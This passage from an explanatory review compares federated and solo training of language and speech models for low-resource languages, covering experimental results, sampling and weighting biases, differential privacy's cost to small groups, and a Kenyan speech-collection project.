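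Two features of the experiment could have skewed this gap in opposite directions. The federated clients stopped training after one check without improvement, while the other models were allowed five, so the federated models may have stopped too early. All the data was machine-translated from one English dataset, so a question in the Basque test could have appeared in the Danish training data, which would help only the models that learned from several languages.

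The scores are also only a rough measure of how well the models write Basque. Basque puts much of its grammar into word endings, and ROUGE-L typically counts a word with one wrong ending as a complete miss. The reference answers are machine translations too, so the scoring partly rewards imitating translated Basque. A second measure, which compares meaning, gave the same order, with 0.864 for the model trained alone and 0.858 for the best federated model.

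### Whether a community should join

These results favour training alone for a community with about 50,000 examples and a model already trained on its language. The community would need a suitable computer either way, because every client in federated training has to train the model locally. Federated training did take far fewer steps, between 11,200 and 75,700 compared with about 481,000 for the eight separate models together, though the different stopping rules account for some of the difference.

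A community might join federated training to get one model for several languages, but even then the gain was modest. The model trained only on Basque scored 0.224 in Spanish, compared with 0.229 for the federated model when each client had data in a single language and 0.242 when the clients' data was most mixed.

Mixed clients clearly worked better, and low-resource languages gained the most. But a Basque archive can't become a mixed client without receiving other people's data, which federation is meant to avoid. Some holders, such as a Ugandan broadcaster with programmes in Luganda, Swahili and English, are already mixed but may have a different problem. *Multilingual Federated Low-Rank Adaptation for Collaborative Content Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) studies social media platforms where every client is multilingual, and lists noise from minority languages among the difficulties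 of averaging. A method that treats a small language as noise may suppress that language.

A community that is unsure whether federated training helps could set aside a few hundred examples, train a model on the rest of its own data, and compare it with the federated model on those examples. It could then keep the better model, but it would already have shared its updates outside the community.

### Small updates and three African languages

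Joining a federation should help a community more when it has few examples of its own. In *Breaking Physical and Linguistic Borders*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested federated prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small block of numbers that the model reads with each text as if they were extra words. When they cut the German training examples for a news-sorting task from 8,000 to 30, accuracy fell sharply for a client training alone but held up in the federation.

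The method also suits slow connections. Five clients exchanged 479 megabytes over ten rounds, or about 5 megabytes per client in each direction per round. Exchanging the whole model would have taken 110,592 megabytes.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on news classification matters more for low-resource languages because it included Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba clients alongside English and French ones. The table gives accuracy in the three African languages.

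| Training | Hausa | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language alone | 75.2% | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Pooled | 80.8% | 84.2% | 64.5% |
| Federated prompt tuning | 66.0% | 86.2% | 57.2% |
| Federated low-rank adapters | 76.6% | 83.2% | 72.5% |

Federated prompt tuning raised scores in Swahili and Yoruba but lowered the Hausa score by nine points. Low-rank adapters raised scores in all three languages, and the gain of nearly 20 points in Yoruba is the most encouraging result for a low-resource language in these experiments.

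The gain for Yoruba may owe a good deal to a weak baseline. The clients that trained alone, like those in the federation, changed only a small part of the model, apparently by prompt tuning. On a similar task in five European languages, clients using prompt tuning reached 64.3% alone and 80.7% in a federation. When they trained all 270 million parameters instead, they reached 86.8% alone and 86.7% in a federation. Federation therefore helped only by making up for the limits of prompt tuning. The comparison for the African languages leaves out full fine-tuning, so the same could be true of Yoruba.

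The paper's headline improvement of 6.9 percentage points is even less impressive. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 39.8% on a three-way test of how two sentences are related, where guessing gives 33%, so neither model was very useful.

### A few sentences per client

In *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) gave each client at most 15 training sentences. They want people to be able to filter abuse on their own devices without sending it to a company. People who knew the languages and the local forms of abuse assembled the dataset, REACT. The federated experiment simulated four clients, whose sentences were in Afrikaans about Black people, in Afrikaans about LGBTQ people, in Russian about LGBTQ people, and in Russian about Ukrainian war victims.

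The results were mixed, although they are reported as consistent improvements. With three sentences per client, federation lowered F1 in five of the eight comparisons (four clients with two models each). With nine sentences, it raised F1 in all eight, by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 15, it raised F1 for every client using the larger model but lowered it for three of the four using the smaller one.

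Federation can't help when there are no training sentences to learn from, yet the federated and separate models still differed by up to 0.08 in that case, presumably because of their random starting values. Most of the gains with nine sentences are smaller than that, so they could be due to chance.

The study gives stronger evidence for using local data than for federated training. Perspective API, a widely used commercial filter for toxic comments, did well in Russian but poorly in Afrikaans, which it does not support, and it missed local slurs in both. Speakers who know those slurs can supply examples with or without federated training.

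### Grouping languages by family

A server can reduce drift by averaging only the updates from similar clients. Language family is an obvious way to group them, because related languages tend to share vocabulary and grammar. Each group then has its own adapter, while the rest of the model stays the same for everyone.

*Communication Efficient Federated Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Adapter* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2023) compared grouping languages by family with grouping them at random. For eight languages translated into English, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, was 34.5 without groups, 35.2 with family groups and 35.1 with random groups. Thai, which did very badly without groups, accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement from family groups. Since random groups worked almost as well, most of the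 benefit came from averaging fewer languages together, whether or not they were related.

Translation between pairs of European languages was harder. Training alone scored 26.3, compared with 23.6 for federation without groups. Grouping by language family did best among the federated versions that exchanged adapters, but it still scored below training alone.

*FedLFC* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives even clearer evidence that the gains came from separating languages. It reports that grouping languages by family cut perplexity from 9.3 to 6.4 in Finnish and from 8.1 to 6.1 in Arabic. But Finnish was the only Uralic language in the experiment and Arabic the only Afro-Asiatic one, so the server had no other adapters in their groups to average theirs with, and they improved because they had in effect left the federation.

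Adapters may also make drift worse. On Europarl, Guo and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.7 when clients exchanged the whole model and 8.9 when they exchanged ungrouped low-rank adapters, and Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in performance on translation tasks. The small updates that make federation practical on a poor connection may therefore need grouping more than large ones do.

### Federations of federations

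*Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more elaborate form of grouping called WorldLM. It arranges participants in a tree, so that a national federation might belong to a regional one, and each level can follow its own laws and privacy rules. Participants share most of the model, but each has its own version of the last one to three layers. When the server combines these layers, it gives more weight to participants whose layers are similar. If a participant resembles another branch of the tree more than its neighbours, the system can send some of that participant's layers to the other branch.

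One argument for federated training is that it could use data from regions with little internet presence and so ease the shortage of it in low-resource languages. The experiments did not test this, because they used French, Italian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian text from mC4, a web corpus, and ran on the researchers' own hardware.

| Training | Average perplexity on each participant's own test data |
|---|---|
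| Each participant alone | 45.5 |
| Pooled | 72.2 |
| WorldLM | 80.5 |
| Standard federation | 153.3 |

WorldLM greatly reduced the harm that federated training did to performance, but participants still got the best results by training alone. Iacob and colleagues warn that the models trained alone are unlikely to work well on other kinds of text, and that they began to overfit the small Bulgarian and Ukrainian datasets. Both objections are fair, but the first may not matter to a Ukrainian publisher that wants a model for its own articles.

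WorldLM's tree also has to group participants with similar data. In an experiment with English text, the researchers swapped two datasets so that medical and general writing were no longer in separate branches. WorldLM's perplexity rose from 73.8 to 140.1, worse than the 107.3 of a standard federation. Someone therefore has to know which participants have similar data before training starts, but it may not be possible to inspect the data to find out.

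### Speech from 316 readers

*Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, Sant and López, September 2026) tested speech recognition with audiobook recordings in eight European languages. Each of 316 simulated clients held one reader's recordings. The table shows the share of words that one of the systems got wrong.

| Language | Hours | Clients | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 251.6 | 15 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
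| German | 160.9 | 19 | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| English | 105.3 | 256 | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Spanish | 83.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Italian | 27.3 | 7 | 12.1% | 23.3% |
| Polish | 25.7 | 1 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Portuguese | 18.5 | 5 | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| Dutch | 12.7 | 4 | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The four languages with less than 30 hours of speech lost 11 to 16 percentage points, and the other four lost 1 to 5. English still lost points despite having 256 of the 316 clients, probably because each English reader had only about 25 minutes of audio. Polish had a single client, and the server picked 30% of clients at random for each round, so most rounds included no Polish.

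Separating the languages explains only part of the loss. When Luque and colleagues gave every client a random mixture of recordings, the overall error rate fell from 14.2% to 12.8%. That was still far above the 7.2% for pooling, although they trained the mixed version for fewer rounds. Differences between languages may matter less here than the difficulty of averaging many small updates.

FedProx helped one system and harmed two others. With a language model already trained on many European languages, it cut the overall error rate from 13.3% to 12.2%. The Dutch error rate fell by seven percentage points, but the German rate rose by nearly three. With a less multilingual model, FedProx raised the overall error rate from 14.2% to 15.0%, and stronger penalties raised it further.

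### A deployment with Hebrew clinical notes

Most of these clients were simulated on the researchers' computers. An exception is *Federated Multilingual Models for Medical Transcript Analysis* (Manoel, Hipolito Garcia and colleagues at Microsoft, 2022), which describes a system built for medical text held at separate sites. The team first tried it on public text in nine languages, with 132.6 million training samples in English and only 34,104 in Hebrew.

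English made up 98% of the data and would have dominated training. In an early version, where each site processed at least 100 samples per round, about 94% of the samples were English, which helped the model learn English but hindered its learning of the other languages. Raising the minimum to 500 and slightly reducing the English quota brought English down to about 73% of the samples. Hebrew rose to 3.4%, more than a hundred times its share of the data.

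With that change, the federated model had a perplexity of 7.0 in Hebrew, compared with 9.4 for pooling and 11.4 for training on Hebrew alone. Neither comparison is even, which weakens the apparent contrast with the Basque result. The pooled model sampled the languages in their natural proportions, with nothing to limit the share of English. The Hebrew-only model trained on about a tenth of the Hebrew samples, or roughly 3,500, while the federated model drew 500 in every round.

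Manoel and colleagues then deployed the system with 2.5 gigabytes of private Hebrew clinical notes at one site and public English text at another. The notes could not be used for central training, even though software had removed identifying details. The resulting model identified medical terms with an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the previous model, which was trained only on public text. It was barely better than the previous model at identifying how the terms were related.

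This is good evidence that private notes contain language that public text lacks, but weaker evidence for federation. Only one site had private data, and it could in principle have downloaded the English text and trained the model itself.

Google's keyboard models are a much larger real deployment, but they seem to be trained one language at a time, so we can learn little from them about training on several languages together.

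### Personalised models

A federation need not give everyone the same model. In the simplest form of personalisation, a client takes the shared model and continues training it on its own data. Manoel and colleagues also blended the two versions:

personalised parameters = α × client's version + (1 − α) × shared version

On the public medical text, the shared model correctly predicted 64.0% of hidden words in French. Further training raised this to 64.9% and blending to 65.1%. The other non-English languages also improved slightly, but English did not, since the shared model already suited it. In German, the best α was 0.9, so the blend was almost entirely the client's own version.

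A client can also keep some layers private throughout training. When Ye and colleagues tried this with the hate-speech models, the average F1 score stayed the same or fell by up to 0.05. With 15 sentences or fewer, a client probably has too little data to train layers of its own.

*FedP²EFT* (2025) trained a shared model federatedly, then adapted it for 15 languages. Clients learned together how to personalise the model, including how large an adapter to use in each part of it. On the sentence-comparison task where prompt tuning barely beat guessing, ordinary low-rank adapters reached 44.3% accuracy in Swahili and 49.7% in Urdu, while learned personalisation reached 73.7% and 74.3%. An earlier method of the same kind reached 73.5% and 73.2%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the new design.

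This approach seems the most promising for a small language, because the shared stage can supply what the client lacks and the final stage undoes some of the drift. It still requires enough local data for the final stage, and it needs to be compared with a client fine-tuning a good public model alone.

### How close the experiments come to poorly connected communities

The studies differ in how realistic their data was, but almost all of them used text that anyone could have pooled.

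| Study | Data | Least-resourced languages | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weller and colleagues | Public parliamentary, UN, news and Reddit text | Lithuanian | Simulated |
| Liu and colleagues | Public talks and parliamentary text | Estonian, Latvian | Simulated |
| Iacob and colleagues | Web pages | Bulgarian, Ukrainian | Simulated |
| Ye and colleagues | Sentences gathered or written by proficient speakers | Afrikaans | Simulated |
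| Zhao and colleagues | Public test sets | Hausa, Yoruba | Simulated |
| Sant and colleagues | Machine-translated instructions | Basque | Simulated |
| Luque and colleagues | Public audiobooks | None | Simulated |
| Manoel and colleagues | Public medical text, then private notes | Hebrew | Separate sites |

Of the languages tested, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Urdu come closest to being low-resource, but even they have news sites and standard test sets. Basque has hundreds of millions of tokens of web text. None of these experiments included a language like Dahalo or Chokwe, for which the starting model may have learned almost nothing and a client might have a few hundred pages.

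Using public data is reasonable for comparing training methods, since researchers need the result from pooled data as a baseline. But it doesn't test the main argument for federation. If private messages and radio archives contain speech that the web lacks, a federated model could beat one trained on all the public text, even after losing some accuracy to drift. The Hebrew deployment suggests this, but it covered only one language and one profession.

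None of these language experiments involved clients in a poorly connected region either. The ultrasound pilot had to deal with slow computers in Algeria, Ghana and Uganda, but it used no text. Google's *Large vocabulary speech recognition for languages of Africa* (2022) named federated learning as a technique that could help but did not try it.

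## How federated data can misrepresent a language community

Federated access can reach messages and recordings that never appear on the web, but the contributors are not a random sample of a language's speakers. A speaker contributing by phone has to own one, agree to take part, meet the system's technical conditions and stay connected long enough to finish. The server then usually gives the most weight to whoever supplied the most text. Each step tends to favour people with more money, steadier electricity and faster connections, so federated data can have a coverage error similar to that of web text.

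### Owning a phone and agreeing to take part

Many speakers have no smartphone, and Miranda and colleagues note that most phones in poorly connected, linguistically diverse regions are low-end. Families may also share a phone, which the system counts as a single client, and most of its text may come from the relative who uses it most.

The keyboard also has to be set to the right language. Google trains separate models for combinations of language and location, such as English in the United States, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). A Lombard speaker who types on an Italian keyboard would presumably contribute to the Italian model, where Lombard spellings look like mistakes.

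People can also decline to take part, and Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLOSS* that these refusals are unlikely to be random, because people may opt out when their data is sensitive or when the model serves them badly. For a small language, this could become circular. If a keyboard keeps changing dialect words to standard ones, the speakers who use those words have the most reason to opt out, and the next version learns even less from them. In Goetze and colleagues' simulations, adding clients did not improve accuracy unless the server corrected for the refusals, because the same kinds of people were still missing.

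### Qualifying for a round and finishing it

An early experiment with Google's keyboard shows how ordinary engineering rules determine whose data a model learns from. In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word model on phones that met the usual charging and Wi-Fi rules, had at least 2 gigabytes of available memory, were in North America and used US English. The model learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones.

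When tested on text stored on phones, the model trained on phones made a correct first suggestion 15.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a model trained on a server with logged text. This is modest evidence that phones hold better training data than logs do. But the test phones presumably had to meet the same conditions as the training phones, so the result does not show how well the model worked for people whose phones never qualified.

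When phones come online also matters. A server that needs results from 6,500 phones and expects 10% to drop out has to wait until 6,500 / (1 − 0.1), or about 7,200, are available. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), phones available only at the quietest times may be left out because too few others are online for a round to start, and phones available only at the busiest times each have a small chance of selection. Phones in a town that gets electricity for a few hours every evening could fall into either group.

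Google's newer, server-based system removes much of this bias. It can use every upload equally often, and Daly and colleagues report that the vast majority of available phones that sent nothing had no eligible data. But a phone still has to meet the charging and Wi-Fi rules to count as available. The older system's 23.9% participation rate was also a share of available phones, so it overstates the share of all users who contributed.

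The harm these rules do depends largely on whether people with cheap phones use language differently from everyone else. *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (2023) suggests that they may, because manufacturers build cheaper phones for particular markets, where people may use their phones differently.

Evidence for such a link comes from movement data. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues sorted 53,253 phones in a European capital into three tiers by age, price and speed. Owners of low-tier phones moved around less and were slightly more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods. High-tier phones also supplied more data, averaging 155 points per trajectory compared with 99 for low-tier phones.

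The researchers then trained a federated model to predict where people would go next. Balancing the tiers across the three groups of phones used for training made errors more even between tiers, improving their fairness measure by up to 34% without reducing accuracy. The study shows that choosing phones by their hardware can also affect which people the training data represents, though language may not follow the same pattern.

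### How typing volume becomes weight

Federated averaging weights each phone's update by its number of training examples. In the experiment by Hard and colleagues, that number depended on how much the phone's owner typed, so people who typed more had more influence on the model.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers | 40% | 60% |
| Phones taking part | 900 | 100 |
| Sentences per phone | 200 | 50 |
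| Total sentences | 180,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight in the average | 97.3% | 2.7% |

Rural speakers are 60% of the community but own only 10% of the participating phones. They also type less, which reduces their weight in training to 2.7%. Giving every phone equal weight would raise that to 10%, still well below their share of the community.

Suppose 70% of city speakers' sentences and 20% of rural speakers' sentences contain English words. If each speaker counts equally, the community average is 40%, but the average in the federated data is 69%. A keyboard trained on this data would suggest English words far too often for most of its intended users.

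### What reweighting can repair

A server that knows which phones are rural can raise their combined weight to 60%. It then has to count each rural sentence 54 times as heavily as a city one. The estimated share of mixed sentences falls back to 40%, but the estimate becomes less precise because so much depends on so few sentences. Survey researchers measure this loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted sentences that would give the same precision:

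1 / (0.4² / 180,000 + 0.6² / 5,000) = about 13,700

The 185,000 sentences are therefore equivalent to only about 13,700. Even that figure is too high, because the formula treats sentences as independent, and sentences from the same person resemble each other. In the extreme case where only the number of people matters, the same formula makes 1,000 phone owners equivalent to about 265.

As with web text, reweighting works only if the rural people who take part resemble those who don't. If the 100 rural phones belong mostly to teachers and health workers, 50% of their sentences might contain English words. The reweighted estimate would then be 58% instead of the true 40%, even though rural speakers as a group had the correct weight.

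Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates two stages of selection:

chance of contributing = chance of enrolling × chance of taking part once enrolled

Suppose a city speaker has a 60% chance of enrolling and, once enrolled, a 20% chance of taking part in a given round, for an overall chance of 12%. If a rural speaker's chances are 10% and 5%, the overall chance is 0.5%, so the city speaker is 24 times as likely to contribute. Morishita argues that most existing corrections deal only with participation after enrollment. In this example, they would still leave the city speaker six times as likely to contribute.

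The full correction divides each update by its client's chance of contributing, so updates from people who rarely contribute count for more. This works only if every relevant type of client has some chance of taking part. Someone without a phone has none, so weighting can't correct for their absence. The server also has to estimate people's chances of enrolling, which normally requires information about those who never enrolled.

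Where that information is missing, Morishita suggests adjusting the weights until the enrolled group matches known totals for the whole population, such as the share living in each region. In experiments with artificial data, accurate totals closed much of the remaining gap, but the correction could be unreliable when the totals were too noisy. For many small languages, no recent census has recorded who speaks them.

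In the simple kind of model that Morishita analyses, an error in the weights can leave a minimum error that more training does not remove. This minimum is proportional to the square of the weighting error, so halving the weighting error cuts it to a quarter. It also rises with the square of the differences between clients, which suggests that the same weighting error would do more harm in a community with several distinct dialects.

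Goetze and colleagues propose a correction for people who opt out because a model serves them badly. The server collects users' satisfaction ratings and uses them to estimate who is missing. The method also needs a characteristic that is linked to satisfaction but does not itself affect who responds, and they suggest a phone's processing power. That choice might fail under rules like those of the 2018 keyboard experiment, because phones with slow processors often have too little memory to qualify.

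### Churches, broadcasters and clinics

Institutions can supply the words of people who have no phone, but they record speech for their own purposes. A church archive may consist mainly of sermons, hymns and scripture, which would add to the religious text that already dominates web corpora in the smallest languages. A state broadcaster may hold mostly news read in a standard dialect, with official names for people and places. Clinic staff write notes about their patients, perhaps in English or French, and include few of the patients' own words.

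Some languages have far more of these institutions than others. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) contrasts Hausa, which has BBC and Voice of America services, with Fongbe, a language of Benin that has very little digital presence. A federation of broadcasters would probably widen that gap.

Weights are also harder to choose for organizations than for phones. Suppose a broadcaster has 900,000 transcribed sentences, a church 90,000 and a clinic 10,000. Federated averaging weights each by its number of sentences, so the broadcaster gets 90% of the weight. Equal weights would give the clinic a third, although far less than a third of what people say is medical. A census might report how many speakers live in villages, but there are no official figures for how much of a language consists of sermons, gossip or bargaining.

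Some biases are common to all the archives. People may speak more formally in church, on air and to a doctor than they do at home. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) proves that no choice of weights can remove such a bias. If each client's bias is a shared part c plus a part b_i of its own, and the weights w_i add up to 1, the average has the bias:

c + sum of w_i × b_i

Changing the weights can shrink the second term but doesn't change c. Comparing the clients doesn't reveal c, because c cancels out of every difference between them. A developer needs outside evidence to find c, such as recordings of people talking at home.

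An institution's interests can also differ from those of the people in its archive. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers and criticises the habit of treating a client as the only party that matters. A hospital can be a client, but its patients bear the consequences when the model performs badly. A federation that treats three hospitals equally may still serve patients at all three badly if those patients speak a minority dialect.

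### Why privacy costs small groups more

The cap and noise used in differential privacy can harm a small group more than a large one, even when they are the same for everyone.

Take first a language with a model of its own. In the method that Xu and colleagues used for Gboard, the server adds noise to the sum of the updates and then divides by the number of clients:

noise in the average = z × C / m

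Here C is the cap, z is the chosen noise level and m is the number of clients in the round. With a cap of 1 and a noise level of 7, the noise is 0.0007 with 10,000 clients and 0.035 with 200. The noise is 50 times larger for the smaller group, although members of both groups get the same protection in that round.

Developers could keep training rounds large for a small language by using the same phones more often, but each extra contribution reveals a little more about a phone's owner. The table illustrates this with Google's two Portuguese models, which both used at least 6,500 phones per round and the same noise level. Lower privacy loss means stronger protection.

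| | Portugal | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated phones | 0.83 million | 16.6 million |
| Rounds of training | 530 | 3,600 |
| Most contributions by one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy loss | 1.86 | 0.45 |

The Brazilian model trained for nearly seven times as many rounds as the Portuguese one, with about a quarter of the privacy loss. Google also made Brazilian phones wait six days between contributions and Portuguese phones only two, which accounts for part of the difference. But a small population limits how long the wait can be. If a language had 50,000 phones, each would have to contribute about every eighth round, or nearly 70 times over 530 rounds.

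The Portuguese model's predictions were still 7.8% more accurate than those of the simpler model it replaced, so a population of under a million phones can be large enough. But many low-resource languages are used on far fewer phones, and Google requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

A different problem arises when a small group shares a model with a larger one. The noise is the same for everyone, but the small group's updates make up little of the average, and the cap may shrink them more than the larger group's. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this by training a model to recognise handwritten digits. They reduced the images of the digit 8 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit.

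| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 97% | 99% |
| Cap and noise together | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with only the cap or only the noise. Using both lowered accuracy much more because unfamiliar examples produce large changes to the model. The cap shrinks those changes to the size of those from other examples, and the noise then obscures them. Larger batches of examples narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee.

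They found the same pattern with language. They trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. Privacy protection barely affected accuracy on the first group but reduced it much more on the second. The task was somewhat artificial, though, because they had given about 90% of the tweets an emoji that hinted at the answer.

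Their federated experiment used posts from 80,000 Reddit users. The private models predicted the next word correctly just over 18% of the time, almost as often as an unprotected model (18.3%). But they used a smaller range of words and were less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. They were more accurate for people with tiny vocabularies, mainly because these users posted emoji and symbols that the software had replaced with one easily predicted marker. The overall score hid these changes. Private models are likely to have the same trouble with a dialect word that few people type as with a rare English word.

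Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three corpora at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models' output was at least 77% shorter, 9% less grammatical and 10% less varied in its word pairs. Developers sometimes release such generated text in place of private originals, and it would be a poor substitute in a language that already has little good text.

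Privacy protection can also appear to reduce bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that differential privacy lowered stereotyping in tests that measured how probable a model rated different sentences, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to writing, answering questions or classifying data. This is consistent with the earlier results, since a model can assign less probability to stereotypes and still predict a dialect badly.

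### Checking text that nobody may read

Volunteers found wrong languages and machine-written pages in web corpora by reading samples, which the developer cannot do in a federation. Secure aggregation hides even the individual updates, and Google's newer system hides the uploaded text from its operator. The system's public log of programs lets outsiders check what Google does with the text, but not whether the text is in the right language.

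Federated data can have many of the same faults as web data. A bilingual user may leave the keyboard on one language while typing in another. A ministry's archive may consist of machine translations from English, and a radio station's transcripts may come from software that has replaced dialect words with standard ones. Counting sentences does not reveal these faults, and weighting clients by how much text they have would favor those with a lot of machine-made text.

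Deliberate poisoning, in which someone contributes false data to change a model's behaviour, is harder to deal with because the usual defences can hurt small groups. A server may reject updates that look very different from the rest, but updates from speakers of a rare dialect also look different. Taik and colleagues cite research in which defences mistook under-represented clients for attackers.

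Reweighting adds to the danger. In the earlier example, suppose an attacker registers five fake rural phones with 50 sentences each. Without reweighting, those phones get 0.13% of the weight. If the server raises the rural share to 60%, they get 2.9%, about 21 times as much. A cap on each update limits the damage if the server applies it after the extra weight, but that order also cancels much of the benefit to genuine rural speakers.

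Differential privacy also makes it harder for developers to trace a mistake to its source. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) shows that differential privacy fundamentally conflicts with having a few training examples account for a model's output. This protects the person who wrote a private message, but developers will have more trouble discovering that a wrong Hausa word came from one bad archive.

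A privacy guarantee might discourage people from checking a system. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone could use such a guarantee to justify releasing a system without further review, although the paper does not address fairness or representativeness.

### What the remedies cost

Recruiting the missing speakers is the most effective remedy, because it adds information that reweighting cannot. Adding 900 city phones to the example would raise the effective sample only from 13,700 sentences to 13,800, while adding 100 rural phones would raise it to 27,100. In stratified recruitment, the organisers set a target for each group, such as women in one district, and keep recruiting until they reach it. They may have to pay for phones, data and travel, and people who cannot read or have no electricity will still be hard to include.

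Choosing existing participants by quota is cheaper, but it selects members of the small group more often. If each round takes 60 of the 100 rural phones and 40 of the 900 city ones, a rural phone contributes 13.5 times as often as a city phone, so its owner gives up more privacy. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that developers training with differential privacy cannot simply repeat or overweight rare examples, because the guarantee assumes a fixed limit on each example's influence.

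*FedSS* (2022), a proposal for selecting clients, acknowledges that including slow phones lengthens training. But a few extra days seem worthwhile for a model that a community will use for years.

Quotas and weights depend on knowing who belongs to which group. Phones can report this, and the server can protect privacy by adding noise to the count for each group. With the standard method and a strong guarantee of ε = 1, the noise changes a count by more than 3 only about 5% of the time. An error of 3 hardly matters in a district with 100 phones but makes the count nearly useless in one with 4. Each further count uses more of the privacy budget, and someone still has to decide how a phone will identify its owner's dialect. For languages with so little training text, asking people which dialect they speak is probably more reliable than using software to detect it.

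Developers can also change the training objective. Suppose one model has a prediction error of 1.0 for city speakers and 3.0 for rural ones, and another has errors of 1.3 and 2.5. The first model scores better under the ordinary objective, because rural speakers have only 2.7% of the weight. A worst-group objective compares models by their largest group error, so the second scores better.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) offers a compromise that raises each client's error to a power before averaging:

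objective = sum of p_k × (error of client k)^(q + 1) / (q + 1)

Here p_k is the client's usual weight. Setting q = 0 gives ordinary training, and larger values of q increase the influence of clients with large errors. In the example, the rural weight is so small that the second model is preferred only once q reaches about 4. Switching to that model raises the error for city speakers.

A worst-group objective can also backfire. A group may have the largest error because its text is in the wrong language or full of transcription mistakes, and training would then focus mostly on fitting the worst data. Under another popular definition, a model is fairer if its performance varies less between clients, so a model that is equally bad for all of them counts as perfectly fair.

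These objectives have had little realistic testing. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed evaluated fairness methods on data from the field concerned. Most split standard datasets, such as images of digits, among simulated clients.

Local auditors can check some of the data that the developer cannot see. A radio station could ask a staff member who speaks the language to read 100 random transcripts and report only how many were wrong, machine-translated or in another language. This takes perhaps a day, but the station has to let someone read the material, and the developer has to trust the report. When the text is on a phone, often only the phone's owner can properly check it.

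Evaluation also requires an independent test set that includes sentences from people outside the federation. Suppose a model gets 90% of city sentences and 50% of rural ones right. It would score 89% on a test drawn from the federated data, but 66% on one that matched the community. A federated test of a thousand sentences would include only about 27 rural ones, so the margin of error for rural speakers would be roughly 19 percentage points. Four hundred rural sentences, each from a different person, would reduce the margin to about 5 points, but collecting them would require fieldwork.

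## Collecting data with speakers and sharing it on their terms

Fieldwork can produce training data as well as test sentences. A project can pay or invite speakers to record, write and check new material, then publish or license it. African Next Voices is one of the largest attempts to do this. Its target is more than 9,000 hours of transcribed speech in 18 languages of South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mali, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025). The South African, Kenyan and Malian teams have reported about 6,600 hours of recordings in 13 languages.

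### How a Kenyan team collected 3,000 hours

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part of the project, which recorded 3,005 hours from 4,677 people. The team chose Dholuo, Kalenjin, Maasai, Kikuyu and Somali, which cover the country's main language families and each have more than 2 million speakers. This choice serves many people but leaves out the more than 50 Kenyan languages that have no public digital resources.

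Local mobilisers, often respected community members, invited people to take part. The team wanted half the contributors to be women and at least 15% to come from each of five age groups. It also wanted 60% to 80% to come from districts where the language is predominant. Contributors gave their consent, then recorded themselves on smartphones with an app the team had built.

About a fifth of the recordings are people reading sentences aloud. The team took some sentences from existing archives and paid native speakers to write others or translate them from English and Swahili. The rest, 2,336 hours, is spontaneous speech. Speakers picked one of 4,727 written questions or 5,469 pictures and talked about it for up to 90 seconds. The team set aside 40% of the data for farming and food, where it expected much of the demand for speech technology.

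The app checked for background noise before it accepted a recording. Reviewers then listened to the submissions and rejected up to 5% of the read recordings and 6% to 17% of the spontaneous ones, nearly always for poor sound. Native speakers transcribed the spontaneous speech word for word and marked any words from other languages. Other staff reviewed the transcripts and verified a tenth of them twice to create a reference set. By the time of the report, the transcribers had finished all the spontaneous Somali and Maasai speech but only 60% of the Dholuo.

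No speaker appears in both the training and the test data. The team published the dataset under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that permits any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the source. Users have to fill in a request form, and a notice forbids using the data for surveillance or exploitation. This ban is probably hard to enforce under such a permissive licence.

### What an hour of speech costs

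Speakers earned 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about $16) per approved hour. Transcribers earned 5,000 shillings (about $38), presumably per hour of audio rather than per hour of work. Pay for speakers and transcribers therefore came to about $54 per transcribed hour. The full cost must be considerably higher, because it also includes reviewers, mobilisers, travel and the app.

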